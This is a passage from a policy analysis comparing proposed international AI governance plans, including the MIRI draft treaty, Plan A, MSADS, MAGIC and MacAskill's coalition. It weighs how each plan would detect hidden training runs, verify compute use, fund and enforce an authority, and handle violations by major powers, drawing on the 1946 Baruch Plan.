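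| MSADS | Run most of the world's frontier chips | Large AI data centres outside its control | A falling compute threshold, with no figure | No dates | Missile strikes by any state | Not stated |

### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose a member state hides 10,000 H100-equivalents in a secret data centre and starts training a model. At half capacity, the site performs about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The training run reaches 10²² FLOP in 34 minutes, 10²⁴ in about 2.3 days, 10²⁶ in about 234 days and 10²⁷ in 6.4 years. Training with 8-bit numbers, as Scher and colleagues assume in their examples, would halve these times.

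The plans differ on when the state breaks the rules. Under the MIRI draft, Plan A and MSADS, the undeclared site is a violation from the start, whatever its owner does there. A Narrow Path requires licences for computing power as well as for training, so the site would probably break its rules immediately too. Under the limit that MAGIC and Trager et al. suggest, the state has 2.3 days before it breaks the rules. It has 234 days under Belfield's original threshold, or longer if the threshold has risen by then, and more than six years under the coalition's. A rule against undeclared sites works best in this case, because it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a building contains chips than to count the operations they have performed.

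Someone still has to find the site, and its size puts it at the edge of what satellite searches have detected. Scher and colleagues nevertheless think intelligence services could probably locate it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other methods. The state also needs time to gather the chips and build the site, so others might discover it before training begins. If they don't, they are very unlikely to catch the run within 2.3 days, but they would have a much better chance over 234 days, since a technician might talk or an investigator might trace the missing chips.

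### Who could stop the run

Plans that rely on the violator's own officials do badly here. Under A Narrow Path, a national regulator could quickly close the site if a private company had built it, but this regulator works for the government that built it. The international commission might notice from its records that chips are missing, and other governments could then impose sanctions. They would have up to 234 days before the run reached 10²⁶ FLOP, which might be enough time to change the government's mind if the country is small and depends on trade.

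Licensing has the same weakness. The auditors that Trager and colleagues propose check regulators rather than data centres, and a government could avoid the rules by making the project military. Belfield's chip registry is more likely to reveal missing chips. Members would then stop selling the state new chips, but it could finish the run with the ones it had. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the state's own safety institute would have to object, and if it kept quiet, the other members would have no agreed penalty. None of the three designs could reliably stop the run in time.

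MAGIC would have cloud providers report large training runs, but a government using its own data centre would have no provider to report it. Other members would have to notice a gap in the chip directory or learn of the site from spies. The draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil leaves disputes to negotiation and lets a party withdraw on six months' notice. If the violator gave notice on the day it began training, it could leave the treaty after about 183 days, 51 days before the run reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Export controls would not take away the chips it already had, so MAGIC would probably act too late unless sanctions worked quickly.

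The coalition's compute threshold would allow the run. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, after about two years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that previously needed 10²⁷. The secret model could therefore become dangerous long before its training run exceeded the threshold. A state with 100,000 hidden chips would exceed it in 234 days, and the members could then exclude that state from AI-related trade. The members' kill switches would not help, because they control the project's own data centres.

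The MIRI draft has the tightest deadlines. Suppose another member complains on the first day of training. If the accused state took the full five days to explain and the Executive Council then immediately ordered an inspection, inspectors would arrive 24 hours later. By then the site would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the upper limit, but it would still need 228 days to reach 10²⁶. A member with strong evidence could ask for an inspection without waiting for an explanation. During the 24 hours before inspectors enter, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, so the state could not easily remove the chips.

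The Council has no deadline, and the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. The other country could then act alone under the article on Protective Actions. The draft could therefore stop a smaller state in time if anyone found the site, but stopping either leading state might require an attack on a nuclear power.

Plan A's designers expect some cheating and try to make it harmless. The secret Chinese project in their scenario has 50 times as many chips as this 10,000-chip site and would still need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This site would have 0.005% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2029. If spies found it, the American and Chinese leaders would decide what to do. Neither government would be likely to destroy the other's data centres over such a small project, so the run might well reach 10²⁶ FLOP. By then, the monitored companies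 should have much better models. But this depends on estimates about secret projects. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Under MSADS, the agency would look for gaps in its own record of chips. Members could vote to reduce the state's access to computing power, and about 30% of them could order the use of remote off-switches. A state that planned to cheat would probably hide chips whose switches did not work. Any other state could then attack the site without waiting for a vote. A state could therefore stop the run well within 234 days, but only if it thought the danger justified the attack.

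### When a state stays outside

Nobody has to search for an open violation, but there may be less time to stop it, because a state that does not need to hide can use every chip it has. With the 231,000 H100-equivalents that China had in October 2025, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about ten days instead of 234. The state would also be breaking no promise, since it never joined the treaty.

Most plans would respond through trade. MAGIC and Belfield's agreement would cut off the outsider's supply of chips, and A Narrow Path would rely mainly on sanctions. The coalition would exclude the outsider from AI-related trade, and members of the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would refuse its AI products. Export controls could prevent the violation if members imposed them years earlier, before the outsider had enough chips, but they could hardly stop a ten-day run. Even over a longer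 period, the outsider might put up with the restrictions. Scher and colleagues note that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Under the MIRI draft, members would also refuse to sell outsiders the equipment for making AI chips. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could forbid such rentals too. If an outsider started a prohibited run anyway, members could take Protective Actions against it. The European governments leading MSADS would issue warnings first, then use sanctions and sabotage, and attack only if these failed.

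Plan A assumes that no third country could do much with AI without the United States or China. That seems reasonable for now, but if either of them stayed out, Plan A would not exist.

### What inspectors can check today

Every plan needs ways to confirm that declared data centres follow the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford study by Harack, Robert Trager, Aaron Scher and others, assesses which agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. Trager also proposed one of the licensing designs, and Scher co-wrote the MIRI draft. The study's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers could split training between many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

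They found that states can already verify an agreement to pool resources, because members of a joint institution can see how it uses their contributions. States cannot yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but probably could after five years of work. MAGIC's members could therefore check their own laboratory today, but could not yet verify the worldwide ban that protects it. Switching chips off is easier to verify than controlling their use, since an inspector only has to confirm that they are not running.

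Verifying how chips are used is harder because governments and companies will not show rivals their models, data and code. Harack and colleagues propose that, while the chips work, equipment in the data centre should produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string derived from the data and code that does not reveal them. The owner later sends the data and code to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check that the material matches the earlier string, test whether it follows the rules, and report only the result. If the owner sent a harmless program instead of the one that ran, it would not match the string.

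Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce these commitments, but researchers don't yet know whether the features can withstand the most skilled attackers. Engineers could instead put new devices in the network between chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to build and install devices outside the chips after only several months of focused work, but they do not know how long this would take on a large scale. New features inside chips would take several years to spread, and governments would find them hard to trust because nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it.

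*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Inspectors could use security features inside AI chips, tap the network between chips, or attach sensors that measure things like power use. They could also learn from whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, a complete version of any one approach could verify an agreement alone, and the others would serve as backups if it failed.

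The approaches that rely on people need little preparation, but a state might staff its secret project with loyal employees who lie well. The technical approaches could allow more precise checks, but a determined state could probably evade them today. Baker and colleagues list many unsolved problems, such as detecting code written to deceive inspectors who repeat part of a training run. They also warn that a monitoring device that can switch chips off needs safeguards against abuse, such as requiring several parties to approve its use.

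Finding the 10,000 hidden chips would depend mostly on people and intelligence agencies, since network taps only work at sites where someone has installed them. Once inspectors had a site to ask about, it would also help to treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors do.

In 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues reported in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no method of AI verification was ready and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the problem, even by some optimistic counts. The US Chip Security Act, still a bill when they wrote, would require AI chips to confirm their location, which could help inspectors notice chips leaving a declared site.

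Fist and colleagues recommend a competition in which teams with small clusters sign mock agreements, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* proposes a red team (a group that tries to defeat the checks) with authority over the tests and a commitment to publish failures. Researchers have also begun to coordinate. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where participants discussed how to develop verification technology and bring it into use.

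Astral Codex Ten allows one or two years for Plan A's monitoring equipment. That may be long enough for a prototype, but two rival governments would need equipment that had survived serious attempts to defeat it. Fist and colleagues expect that if governments want an agreement before such equipment is ready, they will have to rely heavily on their intelligence agencies.

### Before or after dangerous AI exists

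MAGIC, A Narrow Path and the MIRI draft need to start before anyone has built a dangerous model, because they mainly control training. Once such a model exists, a state with 10,000 hidden chips could steal a copy and skip the training run. If the model fitted on 16 H100s, as the largest openly available ones do, the state could run 625 copies and use them to develop better algorithms. Running the copies would not count towards a limit on training, though keeping the chips at an undeclared site would still violate the MIRI draft.

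Plan A and MSADS could start later because they also control how people use finished models. But this makes inspection harder, because inspectors have to know what the models are doing as well as whether anyone is training a new one. The coalition would build dangerous systems itself and try to manage them. Outside its own project, it would mostly control training, so it would also need to prevent theft.

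A fixed compute threshold makes it clear when a training run breaks the rules, but does not show how dangerous the model is. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could measure a run exactly, governments would need separate evidence that the limit prevented the harm they feared. A capability ceiling is closer to what governments care about, but inspectors need access to the model to test it. Plan A's ceiling can therefore restrain companies in monitored data centres, but for hidden projects the plan still depends on counting chips.

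If a company rather than a government has hidden the chips, police could search the building, a regulator could revoke the company's licence, and prosecutors could charge its managers. A Narrow Path would then be one of the stronger plans. If a government is responsible, these measures would work only if another part of that government enforced them. Trade restrictions and military attacks can be used against a state, but they also harm people uninvolved in the violation, and leaders may hesitate to use them until the evidence is very strong. An agreement therefore needs penalties for companies, to deal with ordinary violations, and for states, in case a government protects the violator.

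### Start dates and the pace of AI

Miotti's treaty timetable and that of Trager and colleagues have already failed. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one or two years after November 2025, and the earlier date has passed without one. In 2024, Miotti estimated that superintelligence was three to 15 years away, which would give A Narrow Path until some time between 2027 and 2039. Plan A's deal comes in 2029. The coalition, MSADS and the other two licensing designs have no start date.

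Fist and colleagues report that AI's capabilities in software development double every seven months. At that rate, these capabilities would grow about twelvefold between December 2026 and the start of 2029. A five-year verification effort starting now would finish after more than eight doublings. The trend may slow, and a doubling on this measure does not necessarily mean twice the danger. Still, inspectors would have to control much more capable systems than their equipment was first designed for.

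The plans that must start early have the least time, because AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A plan that manages advanced AI after it arrives has more time, but it still needs an agreement before one developer gets too far ahead. If an AI Futures Project author's July 2026 forecast is right, even Plan A's deal in 2029 might come too late.

Governments could start sooner if they accepted cruder checks. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors could enforce this at known data centres without waiting for new technology. Owners could restart the chips as verification improved. In the meantime, people and businesses would lose many of the AI services they use, and governments would still have to search for hidden sites.

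## Who stands behind the authority in each plan

An international authority relies on its backers for the means to pay inspectors who confirm that chips are off, and to act if the owner turns them back on. It needs money, territory, chips, intelligence about hidden projects, force or a credible threat of it, and consent that outlasts changes of government.

*A Narrow Path* and the licensing designs depend least on their backers, because national regulators would do most of the regulating and the main penalty against a country would be restricting trade with it. The other five plans depend much more on their backers.

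| Plan | Money | Territory and chips | Intelligence | Force | Continued consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Members support it collectively; shares not stated | One neutral site, perhaps in Singapore | Members check each other; little on how | Not stated | Shared benefits; political feasibility set aside |
| Coalition of democracies | Founders invest in proportion to their shares | Half the data centres in the United States, half in other founding countries | Who checks outsiders is not stated | Not stated | Profits and votes; withdrawal not stated |
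| MIRI draft | "Assessed contributions" from Council members | Chips stay in each country, usually with their owners | Mostly members' own agencies | Any member may act | Withdrawal on 12 months' notice |
| Plan A | Companies buy chips; governments send auditors | New data centres within the rival's reach | Mutual audits and spying | Each government can destroy the other's data centres | Fear of retaliation; shared wealth |
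| MSADS | Not stated | Existing large sites, gradually merged | The agency and its members | Any state with the means | Shared computing power; threat of sabotage |

### What the backers would have to provide

The MIRI draft is the clearest about funding. Its Executive Council members pay for the regular budget and decide how to split the cost. But the Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could halt inspections by refusing to agree to a budget, without accusing anyone or leaving the agreement. It is less clear who would compensate the chip owners. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take private property for this purpose but would have to pay for it.

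MacAskill's coalition needs far more money because it builds AI itself. If a training run cost $1 trillion, the United States would owe $520 billion for its 52% share, and the other eight founders would owe $150 billion between them. Selling further shares in stages would help pay for later runs. MacAskill still thinks it might be politically difficult to put $1 trillion into a single project. A parliament that turned against the project could also refuse the next payment.

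A government can seize whatever is on its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every large cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, but the host country's police could still turn them away. MAGIC's neutral site would be harder for the United States or China to take over quietly. But if the laboratory were in Singapore, as Hausenloy and colleagues want, Singapore could not defend it against either country.

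Plan A also depends on the places where chips are made. Astral Codex Ten says that all the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". This oversimplifies the position of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips. Of the plan's two backers, China claims the island and the United States sells it weapons.

An authority without its own intelligence service learns mainly what its backers choose to share. Scher and colleagues considered giving their technical body a service strong enough to reassure every member, but judged this unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments that fear superintelligence will spy on each other anyway. Their draft encourages those governments to share what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses intelligence from its members, which helped it investigate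 undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

This arrangement is weak because the accuser supplies the evidence. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. An AI authority would have the same difficulty judging a claim about a secret data centre, especially if the accuser would not reveal how it knew. Inspectors could settle the matter only if they could visit the site.

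The MIRI draft, Plan A and MSADS all let states attack data centres. The coalition's draft treaty, which Forethought published, has no such provision. Elsewhere, MacAskill's note discusses war as a threat that other countries might make to stop the United States from building AGI alone. The plan therefore considers how the threat of force might bring the United States into the coalition, but not how the coalition would stop an outsider that ignored a trade ban.

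Consent is hardest to secure because no government can fully bind its successors. The coalition's treaty has no withdrawal clause, so it is unclear what a departing founder would do with its part of the encryption key or the data centres on its land. Plan A tries to keep the support of voters and politicians through enormous payments and AI forecasting tools they trust. The later handover to aligned AIs is partly meant to stop a future leader from wrecking the arrangement, but governments would have to keep consenting for about a decade before then.

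### The Baruch Plan

Governments have argued over most of these problems before. On 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto.

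Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban without such an authority. Countries would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the agreement taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. The Security Council veto would remain.

The Americans thought a ban was worthless if a violator could veto its own punishment. The Soviet government saw the veto as its protection against a United Nations in which most members usually sided with the United States. Without the veto, that majority could declare the Soviet Union in violation and authorise action against it. Both worries were reasonable, and no wording could remove one side's worry without making the other's worse.

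They also disagreed about who should give something up first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working. Before that, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and reveal its uranium deposits. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first, which meant the Americans would have lost their advantage before they knew whether anyone else was building a bomb.

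The commission approved a version of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan, which would have limited the veto in the Security Council, then stalled because the commission answered to that council and the Soviet Union could veto the plan there. Better terms might not have saved it, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

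Some of the Americans whose work Baruch drew on thought he was wrong to insist on removing the veto over punishments. He had based much of his plan on an earlier report, overseen by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, that relied more on warning than on punishment. If an international authority owned the dangerous plants, a country that seized one would reveal its intentions at once. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single seizure gave one country all of them. Acheson believed that only war could really punish a great power, whatever the voting rules.

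### Which AI plans repeat the dispute

The MIRI draft combines Baruch's intrusive inspections with the veto that Gromyko wanted to keep. The veto makes the draft easier for the United States and China to accept, but keeping it gives up Baruch's proposal to remove the veto, which was supposed to make his plan enforceable against great powers.

The United States is the only member of the coalition that can veto major decisions by itself. MacAskill's treaty counts enforcement and amendments as major decisions and does not require an accused member to abstain, so the other members cannot punish the United States or change the treaty without its agreement.

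MSADS is closest to the Baruch Plan on this point, because about 30% of members could order a shutdown and no government could block it. China would have the same objection as the Soviet Union did in 1946, since America's allies might easily make up that 30%. The United States could also object if it thought frustrated governments might switch off its economy during a trade dispute.

The coalition would also require other countries to accept limits first, as the United States did in the Baruch Plan. Countries outside the coalition would have to stop frontier training while its project went on to build superintelligence. Baruch offered to dispose of the American bombs at the end of the process, but MacAskill offers only new negotiations within five years of AGI, when the project's members might be far stronger than everyone else.

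Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having both countries register their chips within the same 120 days. But the United States would give up more. In October 2025 it had more than four times China's computing power, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI. An American president would have to explain why that was worth it, particularly if intelligence agencies could not rule out hidden Chinese chips.

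Plan A faces the same difficulty. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that it attracts China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment. Better monitoring would not help much, because the two governments would disagree about what the balance of power should be.

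An important difference from 1946 is that neither government has superintelligence yet. The United States would be giving up a lead in a race rather than a weapon it already had. That should make an agreement easier, as long as neither side feels certain of winning. It also means the best time to negotiate is before a breakthrough shows who is ahead, but that is when the danger is hardest to prove to a sceptical president.

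### When a backer breaks the rules

Suppose the United States has joined one of these agreements and then, during a crisis over Taiwan, decides that it needs better military AI. It sends the inspectors home and starts a forbidden training run in known data centres. With the 1,079,000 H100-equivalents it had in October 2025, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days at half capacity. The other members wouldn't have to search for the violation, but they would have very little time to respond.

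Under the MIRI draft, the United States could veto any finding against itself, but China could still launch air strikes as a Protective Action. The United States would even have promised not to retaliate, because the promise binds every party, including the country under attack. An American president would be very unlikely to keep this promise after Chinese missiles had hit Virginia or Texas. The president could also argue that the promise didn't cover the strike because it was disproportionate, and China could veto any ruling on that claim.

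China would be more likely to restart its own training runs. Scher and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a secret project is about to succeed and leaders might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. The most likely penalty for a violation by one backer is therefore the end of the agreement, which would also punish every country that had complied.

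MAGIC's members could not enforce its rules much better. Their main penalty is to restrict exports of AI chips, but American companies design most of those chips, so the members would need the United States to impose the ban. The Netherlands could stop servicing the machines that make new chips, but that would do its damage over several years and would not affect a training run that lasts two days.

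MacAskill's coalition has the most carefully designed protection against its main backer. Its split encryption keys and kill switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. The other founders would also keep half the data centres, as Acheson and Lilienthal's report would have spread atomic plants among several countries. These measures could restrain the United States where a vote could not. However, they would have to work immediately, and American engineers would have physical access to the switches in American data centres.

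Under Plan A, China could threaten to destroy the American data centres and accept the loss of its own. This might deter a violation better than a council vote would, but it involves no international authority. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* accurately describes the proposed treaty as "basically just an arms control deal". The Consortium could discipline a company in India or Brazil if Washington and Beijing agreed, but not Washington itself.

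One possible remedy is to bar an accused country from voting on its own case. The UN Charter has such a rule for the peaceful settlement of disputes, though not for sanctions or military action. On a council with only two members, this would leave the rival as the sole judge. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may grow, and the rule might work with more members. But the countries with the most leverage over chips include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, all close to the United States. If they joined, China would face judges it did not trust, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

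An authority that cannot bind its backers can still be useful to them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites, with no international authority above them. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for letting each side check the other. The treaty ended after one backer accused the other of breaking it. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left in 2019. Governments might have only days, rather than five years, to argue about a suspected violation involving an AI training run.

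Who backs each authority affects who decides when advanced AI can be built or released. Under the MIRI draft and Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would decide together when superintelligence was safe to build, though either could in practice decide alone by breaking the agreement. The international body would advise them and carry out their decisions. In the coalition, the United States could not lawfully release a model without the agreement of five other founders, so a group of governments would decide as long as it followed the rules. MAGIC comes closest to giving the decision to the body itself, because its researchers must stop when they cannot prove a system safe. But world leaders would share the decision, and the most powerful of them could build their own laboratories.

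This might be acceptable, since two frightened governments could manage the exit more carefully than several companies in a race, and would answer to more people. But the case for such a plan then depends on the judgement of those two governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a similar point about the Consortium, which makes wise decisions throughout Plan A's story. The critic could not tell whether this was a prediction or only a hope.

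### Writing a plan before anyone wants it

Most of these authors know that governments would not sign their plans today. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist, and MacAskill hopes to have a good design ready in case opinion shifts suddenly. Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape it. MSADS adds that some preparation, such as designing institutions and agreeing on which developments would justify intervention, takes years however frightened governments become.

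The technical work in the MIRI draft would be useful to a government that wanted a halt next month. The government would need a definition of an AI chip, a size limit for unmonitored clusters and a procedure for inspections, and it could take all of these from the draft and change the numbers. Without such a text, officials would have to invent them in a few weeks, probably with help from the companies they were trying to control. Critics can also find problems in a draft early, as they did when they noticed that Plan A had no way to settle disputes.

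The defence does not cover who would back the authority or on what terms they would stay. In 1946 governments had both a crisis and a prepared text. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities less than a year earlier, and Baruch could draw on detailed work by scientists and officials. The plan still failed, because better drafting could not make the Soviet Union trust a majority led by the United States. When governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they kept the plan's international inspection but dropped the authority's ownership of dangerous plants. A prepared AI plan might likewise end up as a weaker institution that its authors would not consider safe.

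A crisis could also make agreement harder. If an American AI system attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might decide that it needed its own superintelligence as soon as possible. MSADS warns that countries are more willing to share power while they do not know who will win, so if they wait for a crisis, one of them may know by then and be less willing to share.

Plan A does not claim to create the political will it needs. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that the scenario assumes the government follows the plan's recommendations. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the plan plausible enough to aim for, which is a much weaker claim than saying that governments will adopt it or keep to it.

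Some of the missing terms would be as easy to draft now as the technical ones. The MAGIC plan could include a proposal for dividing the costs, MacAskill could say what happens when a founder leaves, and MIRI could write a rule for cases against a Council member. Governments might reject all of these proposals, but their objections would show which powers they were prepared to give up.
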